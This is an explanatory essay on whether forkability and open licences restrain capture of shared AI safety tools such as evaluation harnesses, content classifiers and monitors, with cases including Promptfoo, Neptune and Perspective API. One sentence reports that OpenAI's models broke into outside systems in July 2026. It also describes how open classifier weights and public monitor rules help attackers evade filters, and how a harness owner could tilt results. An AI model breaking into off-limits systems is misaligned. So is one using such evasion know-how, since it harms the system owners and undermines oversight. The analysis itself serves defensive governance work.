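# Forkability as a Check on Captured AI Safety Tools

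## AI safety tools and the argument for making them copyable

AI safety tools are the programs and models people use to test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Good ones are expensive to build, so many organisations end up sharing a few. A shared tool is captured when one party controls it and can bend it to its own interest, against the interest of the other users. For example, a developer that controls a test its competitors also rely on could tilt the test in its own favour, perhaps without anyone noticing.

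Open-source software suggests a remedy. If the tool has an open licence, which lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it, its users can copy it and carry on without the owner. Forkability is their legal right and practical ability to do this and keep the tool useful. But people who want to defeat the tool can copy it under the same licence.

### Harnesses, classifiers and monitors

Suppose a company has built a chatbot for a pharmacy chain's customers. Before release, the company wants to know how easily a user could talk the chatbot into arranging a prescription drug for someone without a prescription. For that it needs an evaluation harness, software that tests an AI model and scores the results. The company supplies a model and a set of test questions, and gets back scores and a log of every exchange.

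*Inspect* is a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It divides the work into three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with columns for prompts and targets, where a target is either the right answer or guidance for grading. In the simplest case, the solver sends each prompt to the model and collects the reply, but it can also run a long conversation or give the model tools. The scorer compares the reply with the target, by matching text or by asking another model to grade it. In one sample from the documentation, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, the question is where she will look for it, and the target is "pantry". The pharmacy company's prompts would be attempts to get drugs from the chatbot, and its targets would describe what counts as a proper refusal.

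The test questions are separate from the harness, and a different organisation often maintains them. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but a London nonprofit maintains the package that contains them, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*.

The other frequently mentioned harness is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), it covers over 60 academic benchmarks, powers a popular public ranking of open models, and is used internally by dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by lm-eval's developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes it as an "orchestration" library, meant to run any benchmark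 on any model reliably and leave the choice of benchmarks to the user.

A harness is less neutral than it sounds because it also fixes how questions are put to the model, which can change scores a lot. Biderman and colleagues gave five models the same set of science questions in two common prompt styles. Switching from the first style to the second raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. The maintainers of lm-eval chose a default set-up for each task, and users can override it, but many presumably don't.

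Once the chatbot goes live, the company uses content classifiers to check customers' messages and the chatbot's replies. A content classifier is a model that judges whether a text, image or other item breaks a stated policy. It takes in a single item, and some classifiers also take in the policy's wording. It outputs a category or a score, and the company decides how high a score must be before it blocks the message. AI labs build many of these classifiers because training them takes much the same skills and computing power as training other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one that outsiders can download.

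A classifier that looks at one message at a time will miss a customer who asks for the same drug in thirty slightly different ways. A monitor is meant to catch such patterns. It is software that watches an AI system or platform in use, takes in a stream of events (messages, logins, the classifier's own verdicts), and issues alerts, labels or blocks based on its rules or models. The chat platform Discord built one such monitor, Osprey, and donated it through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that releases such software. Osprey can check events against thousands of rules, which each platform's analysts write themselves. It runs at organisations such as the social network Bluesky that handle on the order of a hundred million events a day. Suspicious cases can then go to human reviewers, for whom ROOST offers a console called Coop. ROOST adapted Coop from Cove, a commercial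 product whose intellectual property it acquired.

Monitoring AI agents is a younger field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists two frameworks for experiments on monitors, one from the institute and one from the research group Redwood Research. The same list gives a fair idea of who builds safety tools in general, with entries from government institutes, nonprofits such as METR, companies such as Hugging Face, and individual programmers.

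### What a fork is

A fork is a copy of a project that people develop separately from the original, under different control. Programmers also use the word for a personal copy in which a developer prepares a change before sending it back to the original project. *Forks*, part of Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, traces this second sense largely to the code-hosting site GitHub. These personal copies are routine and don't change who controls the project. Only the separate, lasting kind is relevant to capture, so "fork" from here on means that kind.

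Forks can be friendly. The lmms-eval project began as a fork of EleutherAI's harness and grew into a tool for models that handle images as well as text. EleutherAI now recommends it to its own users. Forks are harder to resolve when both sides claim to be the real project, because nobody can tell from the code which side is right. According to *Producing Open Source Software*, the real project is whichever version enough developers and users believe it to be, unless somebody owns the trademark or the web address and can decide the question outright.

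### What the licence permits

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, says that open source gives recipients both access to the code and a "perpetual right to fork" it without further fees. Its *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten criteria for a licence. Two are especially important for safety tools: the licence may not exclude any person or group, and it may not exclude any field of use.

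Within those limits, licences differ in what they require of people who change the code. Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD require little beyond credit to the authors. Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company may build permissively licensed code into a proprietary product that it sells. Inspect is released under the MIT licence, so a lab could improve it and keep the improvements to itself.

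Copyleft licences are meant to stop that. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* defines copyleft as a requirement that anyone who redistributes a program, changed or unchanged, pass on the freedom to copy and change it. Most copyleft licences impose this duty only when someone distributes the software, so a lab that alters a copyleft harness and runs it solely on its own machines does not have to share its changes. One variant, the Affero GPL, also covers people who offer the altered program as an online service, which is how many companies would use somebody else's classifier.

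Source-available licences let people read the code but withhold other rights. The Open Source Initiative's board objected to one of these, the Server Side Public License, in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, after the software company Elastic adopted it to stop cloud providers from selling its software as a service. Anyone could inspect a safety tool released on such terms, but the owner's competitors, who are the people most likely to need a fork, might not be legally allowed to run one.

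All of this assumes that the tool is a program, which other programmers can rebuild from its source code. But a classifier is mostly a trained model, and its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine how it turns an input into an output. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* notes that even a system's creators find the training process hard to repeat reliably. Open weights means publishing these numbers, with or without the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative doesn't consider weights alone enough to call a model "open source", because outsiders can run and adapt the model but can't retrace how it was made. If the pharmacy company's classifier fails to recognize Spanish slang, an outsider with the weights can train it further on Spanish examples but can't find out what was missing from the original data.

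The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open source AI system to come with its parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data that its developers may legally share, and a detailed description of the data they may not. Some critics want all training data released. The Initiative answers that this would limit open source AI to a tiny niche, and that practitioners don't necessarily rely on the original data when they modify a trained model. If that is right, a classifier with open weights is usefully forkable, though less so than a harness.

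### The argument in five premises

The case for putting shared safety tools under an open licence runs as follows.

1. One lab can capture a shared safety tool. The motive is plain enough. Of evaluations in general, Biderman and colleagues write that "they are advertisements", and they complain of a norm by which developers "grade their own homework". Some labs have acted on the worry: Anthropic handed its testing tool Petri to a nonprofit so that it would stay independent of any AI lab.

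2. An open licence gives outsiders a real ability to copy the tool. The legal right comes with the licence. The ability also takes engineers, money and computing power, which no licence supplies. As of May 2026 ROOST had received numerous contributions from volunteers and partners but had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team.

3. That ability, used or merely threatened, restrains the owner or replaces it. Nyman and Lindman (2013), in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, call the ability to fork a central freedom of open source. In Producing Open Source Software's *Social and Political Infrastructure*, Fogel argues that the possibility of a fork does far more work than actual forks, which are very rare: a split hurts everybody, so people compromise to avoid one, and no maintainer can be a true dictator. The same handbook has a warning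 for tools that belong to labs, however. Where one company pays most of the developers, they are unlikely to join a fork that their employer opposes.

4. What the owner controls is the copyable thing, and not a position that only one party can hold. Anyone can duplicate the code of lm-eval in a minute. Its standing is harder to duplicate. Hundreds of papers have used that harness, and a new score is worth more when readers can set it beside the old ones. This is a network effect, a rise in a thing's value to each user as more people use the same thing, and a fork with identical code starts without it.

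5. Openness costs less in help to attackers than it gains. The gains go beyond the option of leaving. ROOST argues that open safety software lets outsiders audit it, reduces dependence on a single vendor, and reaches platforms that could never afford to build their own. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives trust and wide participation as the reasons for opening Inspect.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should want the owner of a shared safety tool to publish it. Someone who accepts all but the claim about attackers can agree that forkability restrains owners and still think its drawbacks too great. The answer may also vary by tool. The pharmacy company could reasonably want an open harness for comparing models from several suppliers, but a secret classifier.

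### The argument against publication

Opponents of publication can accept that capture happens and does harm, and still object that safety tools, unlike word processors, have adversaries who will read whatever is published. Someone who wants pills from the pharmacy's chatbot and can reach it only through the website has to try one message at a time, and each failure leaves a trace that the monitor can pick up. If that person has the classifier's weights, they can test a million phrasings at home, unseen by the company, and then use one that works on the website. If the monitor's rules are also public, they know how many attempts they can make per hour without triggering an alert. Published test questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, which is called test contamination. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves, because it may reflect memory.

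Users who fork a captured tool cannot undo what attackers have learned from studying the original, and attacks that got past the original will get past the fork until somebody retrains or rewrites it. Other users may be able to fix capture later by complaining, calling in a regulator, paying for a rival tool, or persuading the owner to hand the project to a neutral body, but nobody can unpublish a defence. The owner also cannot choose who reads it. The Open Source Initiative says an open licence cannot keep out "evil people": "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

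When companies share a classifier, a phrasing that gets past it at one company gets past it at all of them. Open weights favor attackers, who need only the weights to attack the classifier, while defenders who want to rebuild it from scratch need the training code and data.

Opponents can make these arguments without endorsing security by obscurity, which means relying mainly on secrecy about how a system works to protect it. Details can be worth hiding if that slows attackers down, alongside other safeguards. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much faster attackers can break through a tool's defenses when they have a copy, and how much faster defenders can find and fix the same flaw when outsiders can also look for it.

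## How one lab can capture a safety tool

### What counts as capture

To capture a shared tool, a lab must be able to bias it in its own favor at the other users' expense. Controlling the tool gives a lab the means to do this, but capture also depends on how easily users can detect the bias and switch to another tool. If users would notice a biased test within a week and move to another one, the lab would gain little from biasing it, even though it controls the test.

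Ownership alone is therefore not capture. Every tool needs a steward, the person or body that maintains it and controls its releases, name and hosting, and many stewards have no model of their own to promote. Neglect isn't capture either, because a steward who stops fixing bugs harms the users but gains nothing by it. An owner who shuts a tool down for everyone, itself included, has ended the tool rather than biased it, although the power to do so gives the owner leverage over anyone who depends on the tool. A tool may also dominate without being captured, because it is the best one and its owner treats all models alike. Dominance does raise the stakes, since a biased test affects more people when it is widely used.

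A lab may also have the power to tilt a tool and never use it. A rough test of misuse is whether the lab would have made the same decision if none of its own models were being compared. Outsiders can rarely tell, so it makes sense to worry about who holds the power as well as about proven abuses. A lab can acquire the power by buying a tool, running a service that it can withdraw, setting defaults and definitions that others leave alone, or paying for a tool's upkeep.

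### Purchase

Promptfoo is a program for testing AI applications, partly by attacking them. When a company tests its chatbot, Promptfoo sends messages that an attacker might use, records the ones that work, and uses them to devise harder ones. Ian Webster started it in his spare time while leading an AI engineering team at Discord, and in 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

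By the time OpenAI acquired Promptfoo, more than 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it, Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. OpenAI now owned a testing tool that its competitors used. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's own website named teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

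OpenAI pledged to keep Promptfoo open source under its existing, permissive MIT licence, and the founders promised to continue supporting a range of providers and models. Both promises appear to have held so far. The project page, which describes Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI", still gives the licence as MIT and still offers side-by-side comparisons with rival models. *Promptfoo*, a review by Cankurt updated in November 2026, lists recent releases that added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and for newer versions of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The review counts 394 contributors, up from about 248 at the time of the sale, though the count doesn't show how many work for OpenAI. It also calls the future of the open-source project unclear.

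OpenAI has sent more users to Promptfoo. In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, a guide from June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own testing service, and recommended Promptfoo instead. *Working with evals* gives the shutdown date as 30 November 2026. Evals was also under OpenAI's control, since it ran on OpenAI's platform, but it could test other companies' models too, as *Evaluate external models* explains. The move makes users less dependent on OpenAI in one way, because they keep their Promptfoo tests in files and can run them on their own machines. But it also makes more people depend on default settings that OpenAI controls.

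The purchase gave OpenAI the means to capture Promptfoo, but it does not prove that OpenAI has done so. If anything, the releases since March suggest that it has not.

Customers of Neptune, another company that OpenAI bought, fared worse. Neptune sold a dashboard that let developers track thousands of measurements while a model trained and spot runs that were going wrong. Its founder announced on 3 December that Neptune would wind down its external services within months (Niedźwiedź, 2025, *We are joining OpenAI*). OpenAI had been a customer for more than a year, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that it planned to keep the tools for its own use.

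The sale did end the service for outside users. Neptune (2025) announced that on 5 March 2026 it would switch off the hosted service and irreversibly delete any customer data still there. Three days later it would remove the software packages that other customers downloaded to run Neptune on their own machines, though those customers could individually negotiate a longer transition. Neptune offered refunds, an export tool and guides for moving to six other products, and it said that no customer data would go to OpenAI. Other labs therefore lost a tool that OpenAI kept, but they could switch to other products, and the main burden was probably the work of moving.

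OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo and Neptune within about three months of each other. The outcomes differed in large part because anyone with a copy of Promptfoo could have kept running it whatever OpenAI decided, while most of Neptune's customers had only an account.

### Withdrawal of a service

The best-documented case of dependence on a company's service is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. A program sends Perspective a short text over the internet and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity" (roughly, rudeness that makes people leave a conversation). The service was free, eventually covered 18 languages, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

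Researchers adopted Perspective as a measuring instrument. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with Perspective, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data for language models. The other 18 were general critiques. Perspective's price, speed and association with Google all encouraged its adoption, as did a network effect. Once well-known benchmarks had built it in, new papers also had to use it to produce comparable results.

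Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time, with good reason, because slurs and coded language change. But it didn't number the versions or keep a public log of changes, so nobody outside could tell which model had produced a given score. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and three colleagues (2023) sent old texts through the service again, including RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings for a language model to continue. About 10,000 of these prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. GPT-3's toxicity score on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text it had written was the same.

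This distorted a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark that adds models as they appear, had scored its models at different times and so with different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon's team rescored the output of all 37 models at the same time, the order changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 34th place to 23rd, because its outdated score had made it look worse than it was. Nobody had planned the distortion, and it arose when HELM had been running for only about six months.

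The problem was worse where developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to test the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues describe how its errors carry over from one step to the next. Perspective is too quick to flag African-American English, along with gay and transgender people's writing about themselves. A developer who filters training data with it deletes too much of this text, and the resulting model learns less about how these people write. When Perspective then scores the finished model, it can't detect what the filter removed, and the model may score well partly because it has inherited Perspective's mistakes. Google owned Perspective and reported filtering its own training data with it, so a Google model could have an advantage on a Perspective-based test. Google was not the only developer with access to this advantage, since Perspective was free for others to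 use and Cohere built a related filter.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will end on 31 December 2026 because AI has moved on and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with migration. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or produce a new one. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which can be compared with future tools' scores but can't be used to score a new sentence. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training examples.

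Calling the closure capture would be a stretch, because Jigsaw gains no obvious advantage over anyone by it. Hartmann and colleagues complain about dependence on Jigsaw, and do not accuse it of skewing scores in Google's favour. For most of a decade, Jigsaw could change the field's main measure of toxicity without anyone knowing. Its users had no good substitute, and even Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data. Jigsaw was therefore very well placed to abuse the tool if it had wanted to.

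Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their case. Their position paper uses qualitative evidence and a survey of papers to argue that the loop between filtering and grading amplifies errors, but it doesn't measure by how much. They looked mainly at Perspective's known failures. These are unusually easy to find because Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their tools, including its own tests for bias. The amount of criticism therefore doesn't prove that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. In real-world tests of hate-speech detection, Perspective did badly but still beat the academic models.

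### Defaults and definitions

Perspective also shows how much power comes with writing a definition. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if either part of the definition applied. Researchers then used the scores to study hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, so one company's labelling rule affected findings on all three. Some people now worry that OpenAI's classifier will set the meaning of "safe" in the same way.

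Default settings can matter as much as definitions but get less attention. HELM and the original RealToxicityPrompts study used the same prompts and classifier, yet *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* warns that their toxicity results are not comparable. The original study generated 25 continuations of each prompt, while HELM generated five. More continuations give a model more chances to produce toxic text, so its highest toxicity score will tend to be higher. HELM also used the score for the first section of a text that Perspective identified, while the original study used the score for the whole text.

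An evaluation has more settings when the model under test is an agent, which works through many steps and uses tools. Developers also use "harness" for the software that supplies an agent's tools and memory and determines when it retries or stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes these product harnesses from evaluation harnesses like EleutherAI's. An agent's score can depend on both. In one comparison the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of 50 programming tasks in one product harness and six in another.

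Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software problems, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a shared harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the shared harness. Adding a single search tool reversed the ranking of two other models.

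In other measurements, the harness mattered less. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared models and harnesses across many benchmarks and found the range between models 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. This need not conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues, which they limit to long tasks and models of similar ability. Any comparison that mixes strong and weak models will show a wide range between models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models and found no harness that was consistently best. Averaged over the models, no two harnesses differed, but on individual models the gap between two harnesses ranged from 14 points in favor of one to 9 points in favor of the other. Some of that variation was noise, and in one case simply repeating a run changed the score enough to look like an effect of the harness.

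The average offers little reassurance about capture, though. A lab that wanted to tilt a comparison would only need a harness that suits its own model better than a rival's. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found hints of such a pattern in a setting close to the pharmacy's. It tested whether four models would follow a bank's rules of conduct, with 156 cases for each model in each of five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model, at 93.6%, in a harness that included a reviewer, but the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules. Another model did about equally well in all five. The margins of error overlap, so the exact ranks are unreliable, but a buyer who had used only one of these harnesses could easily have picked the wrong model.

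Safety results can vary much more. After OpenAI's models broke into outside systems in July 2026, the company built a test of how readily a model attacks systems that are off limits. Gertler and colleagues report that in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company replaced its research set-up with the harness and instructions of a finished product. The figure comes from the developer and applies only to that test, but it suggests that a lab that can choose any harness has considerable control over how safe its model looks.

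### How an outsider might notice a tilt

Suppose a lab called Larch owns the harness that most companies use to compare chatbots, and also sells a chatbot. The pharmacy company tests Larch's model and a competitor's, trying 200 times with each to get drugs without a prescription. The competitor's model refuses 188 times (94%) and Larch's refuses 184 times (92%). But the competitor's model reasons at length before it answers, while Larch's answers immediately.

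In its next release, Larch lowers the default limit on reply length. The new limit cuts off 16 of the competitor's replies before the refusal, and the scorer counts a reply with no refusal as a failure. The competitor's score drops to 86% while Larch's stays at 92%, and a company that runs the test for the first time that month buys from Larch. Larch explains in the release notes that the new limit makes tests cheaper, which is true, and the code contains no reference to either model.

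An outsider would first need to know that the old and new scores came from different settings. For that, each score must be published with the harness's release number and the settings used. EleutherAI's harness does part of this. Each test has a version number, and contributors who make a change that breaks comparison with old results must raise it and log the date and reason. Gertler and colleagues want a fuller record that also covers changes during a run. They add that a record a system produces about itself is only as reliable as the system, so it would help the outsider to have the source code of both releases too. Perspective's users had neither the source code nor the version numbers.

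The next step is to get the replies themselves, since anyone who read a few of the competitor's failures would see sentences that stop halfway. Pozzobon recommends that researchers publish what their models wrote along with the scores and the date of scoring. Pozzobon also recommends that a benchmark like HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model joins, which would show whether the scoring tool had changed.

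All of this works only if nothing else changes. If the competitor updated its model in the same week, the outsider can't tell which change lowered the score. The same problem arises when one AI model grades another and the judge changes. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* explains that the program picks a default judge based on the user's login credentials, so a team with an OpenAI account and a team with an Anthropic account may get different judges for the same test. The built-in OpenAI judge is currently GPT-6 Sol. Users can choose another judge with one setting, and nothing suggests that the default favours OpenAI's models. But GPT-6 Sol runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user who has copied all of Promptfoo's code can't tell from it whether the judge still grades as it did last month.

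Chance can also produce a difference between two runs. If two runs of *n* prompts give success rates *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/*n*. This measures how far luck alone tends to move the difference. For rates of 94% and 86% with 200 prompts in each run, it is about 3 points, so a fall of 8 points is unlikely to be luck. With 50 prompts it is about 6 points, and the same fall might be luck. If Larch were more cautious and settled for an advantage of 2 points, an outsider would need roughly 1,500 prompts in each run to have a fair chance of detecting it. Even with 445 tasks, *What Does a Harness Buy?* could not rule out a difference of 2 points between harnesses for most individual models.

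Reading the code takes much less work. Anyone who compared the two releases would see the new limit at once, however small its effect on the scores, and this is probably the strongest reason to want a lab-owned harness to be open. Someone still has to look, most likely an engineer at the competitor, who has both the motive and the skill. That engineer could show that the change hurt one model and not the other. Proving that Larch intended this would be far harder, but users can restore the old limit without proving intent.

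### Funding

A lab can also gain influence over a tool it doesn't own by paying for its upkeep. Someone has to employ the maintainers and buy computing time, and a lab that does so can get the features it wants built first. It can also threaten to stop paying. This route is the hardest to document, since the only trace may be a test that nobody wrote.

Perspective was free to use and had a single funder, so nobody else was in a position to keep it running when Jigsaw moved to other work. Hartmann and colleagues recommend sharing the cost among several institutions, so that one can leave without ending the service. They concede that no lasting model for this exists, that grants run out long before the need for maintenance does, and that they haven't estimated the cost. They point to MLCommons, a nonprofit whose working group on AI risk includes companies, academics and civil society. In 2022,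 MLCommons took over Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta. Anthropic transferred Petri in a similar way.

Money and access raise the same concern about the people who test models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside. The rules provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. OpenAI evidently accepts that working closely with a lab could bias an assessor's judgement, or at least appear to. A program's maintainers can have the same conflict of interest, but they are usually not subject to such rules.

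### Whether a lab's money improves the tool

A tool may benefit more from being owned by a lab than from staying independent. Webster and D'Angelo said they sold to OpenAI because it offered them more resources, as well as access to research on the models. Independent projects are often short of staff. ROOST, for example, lacks full-time engineers.

Some evidence supports them. Haese and Peukert studied 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub and compared activity before and after a new company began to contribute. Contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year, whether a community or a firm ran the project. They also found that after Microsoft adopted Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's browser, new contributors arrived and people reported and fixed more security flaws.

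These findings apply only loosely to Promptfoo. Microsoft joined a project that Google already led, so two competitors worked on the same code and could monitor each other, whereas OpenAI bought Promptfoo outright. Companies may also prefer to join projects that are already growing, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. The number of contributors is also weak evidence of whether a test is fair. Haese and Peukert warn that a shared project can become a chokepoint if its main sponsor's incentives change, and they urge regulators to ask who maintains it and who decides which features are added.

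How much the objection matters depends on what a user wants from the tool. If the pharmacy company is looking for holes in its own chatbot, it wants the strongest attacks, and OpenAI's engineers may be very good at writing them. If it is choosing between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, even a small bias in the tool could do more harm than the extra features do good. The improvements also make the tool harder to leave, because the further Promptfoo pulls ahead of the alternatives, the more its users will put up with from its owner. Users could benefit from OpenAI's money with less risk if they were able to take a copy of the tool elsewhere and keep it working.

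## What must be copied for a fork to work

In *Producing Open Source Software*, Karl Fogel argues that the mere possibility of a fork restrains a project's leaders. He compares them to a ruler whose subjects can copy her whole territory at any moment and move to the copy. She would have to govern carefully, because her subjects would leave if she made bad decisions.

The argument depends on the copy being about as good as the original. If the subjects could copy the land but not the water supply, the ruler would have much less reason to be careful. Fogel accepts that forks have this problem, and lists trademarks, money and hardware among the things a fork may have to leave behind. He says that an open licence guarantees freedom only to people who want to fork badly enough and have the resources. The licence gives everyone the same right to fork, but the ability depends on who is forking and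 what they need to copy, so a rival lab with fifty engineers might easily fork a tool that a pharmacy chain could not.

### Copying a whole organisation

Academics have thought about this because they depend on shared services such as ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifier. Bilder, Lin and Neylon (2015) argued in *Principles for Open Scholarly Infrastructures* that even a well-governed service can drift away from its users' needs, so the users should be able to rebuild all of it. They asked for open-source software, open data, regular public copies of the data, and a promise not to use patents against anyone who rebuilds the service. Public copies matter because permission to use data doesn't help much if you can't get the data. Bilder and colleagues expected forking to remain expensive but thought the possibility would keep everyone cooperative. They recommended treating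 anything that makes a fork harder as a warning sign.

POSI Adopters' *POSI version 2.0* (2025), the current version of these principles, also recommends that each organisation deposit its code and data with an independent archive. The organisation should publish a "living will" that explains how its assets, services and staff would pass to a successor, and keep enough money in reserve to carry out the transfer.

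Bilder's *Comments on Proposed POSI 2.0 Revisions* (2025) calls open code, data and patents a "poison pill" against hostile takeovers, since the community can always leave the new owner. OpenAI bought Promptfoo even though anyone could copy its code, which suggests that openness doesn't always deter buyers. OpenAI presumably wanted the engineers and the technology for its own platform, and a fork would take away neither.

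Martin Paul Eve, who works at the scholarly registry Crossref, reduces the principles to one test on eve.gd: "can someone fork you?" Eve complains that nobody has tried this on any of the key scholarly services. An organisation can publish everything and still fail, for example because its code is too messy for an outsider to run. Eve would like a funder to pay for trial forks. A trial fork of an evaluation harness should be fairly cheap, because an outsider could install the copy on a clean machine, rerun an old test and check whether the scores match.

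### What a fork needs

**Licence and code.** The owner chooses the licence, which covers only the code the owner publishes. Serious testing requires more than the harness. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, researchers also need somewhere safe to run untrusted programs, a way to manage their calls to model providers, and computing power to host models. Most teams build this from scratch, and the institute has published parts of its own system to save them the work. That work can be considerable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

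**Weights.** A model's owner can keep its weights private or release them on terms more restrictive than an open licence. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts their use and is explicitly revocable. Anyone who forks a classifier released on such terms could later lose the right to run it.

**Training data and annotation rules.** Annotation rules are the instructions for the people who label a classifier's training examples. The owner can withhold both the rules and the examples, and privacy law may require it to. Hartmann and colleagues consider annotation part of the measuring instrument. Outsiders can measure how often Perspective wrongly flags African-American English, but they can't tell whether the errors come from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they labeled.

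**Name.** A fork normally has to choose a new name, because the owner keeps the old one. MeatballWiki, an early wiki about online communities, adds that a fork also leaves behind the web address that others link to, the mailing list and the bug database. A good enough fork can overcome these losses. Producing Open Source Software gives the example of GCC, a widely used compiler, which developers forked under the name EGCS and improved faster than the official maintainers did. When distributors of operating systems began to switch to EGCS, the GCC maintainers adopted its code as the official GCC.

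**Hosting and package registry.** Most users of Inspect install it by typing `pip install inspect-ai`, which downloads the program from a package registry, a public store of software. If outsiders forked Inspect, the same command would still download the institute's version. The registry's operator decides who controls each package name, whatever the licence permits.

joost.blog's *Stewarded open source is not enough* recommends asking, of any open-source tool, who can cut you off. In September 2024, the hosting company WP Engine lost access overnight to WordPress.org, which distributes updates for the website software WordPress. WordPress was open source and had full-time maintainers, but one person owned the distribution site and could decide alone. The post's author co-founded a rival distribution system, so he has a stake in the matter, but anyone can apply his checks. They ask who owns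 the update servers and the trademark, whether outsiders may mirror the downloads without permission, and whether any document binds the steward. They also ask whether the steward has cut anyone off before and which government could order it to. In October 2024, about a dozen developers with ties to Russia lost their places on the Linux kernel's list of maintainers, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, connected this with sanctions.

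**Maintainers.** The Ruby programming language has its own registry, RubyGems.org. The nonprofit Ruby Central paid for the servers, while volunteers and part-time contractors maintained the software. In September 2025, Ruby Central removed long-standing maintainers' control over the code repositories and over the registry entries for two central tools (Brockmeier, 2025, *The RubyGems.org takeover*). Several of the maintainers blamed pressure from a sponsor, which Ruby Central denied. The maintainers could legally copy the code, and some began to build an alternative service, gem.coop, but they couldn't take RubyGems.org with them.

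Ruby Central, by contrast, kept the servers but lost much of the group that knew how to run them. Its *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the service had no written operating instructions until a contractor began writing them in July 2025. No licence could have given Ruby Central the maintainers' unwritten knowledge, or obliged anyone to work on gem.coop.

**Money.** Ruby Central budgeted $1.4 million for RubyGems.org in 2025. One back-up on-call rota of engineers cost $48,000 a year. Most AI testing tools are cheaper to run than a registry, but they still need funding. Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests for Inspect, has a fundraising page, Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, which lists the British and American government institutes and METR among its users. The maintainers don't have time to handle everyone's changes. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*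 says the project now accepts code only from pre-approved contributors. Other people can report a fault, but if the maintainers disagree, those people have to fork the library or accept the fault.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, thinks forking has become too expensive to be practical in most cases, according to a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026). Bilder is more optimistic and lists five large projects, including the office suite that became LibreOffice, that outsiders forked without getting the trademark or the private data. Both could be right, since the projects on Bilder's list were popular enough to attract money and developers.

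A fork also needs access to the models under test. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the developer decides who may query it, regardless of the harness's licence.

The table applies these layers to a typical tool of each kind.

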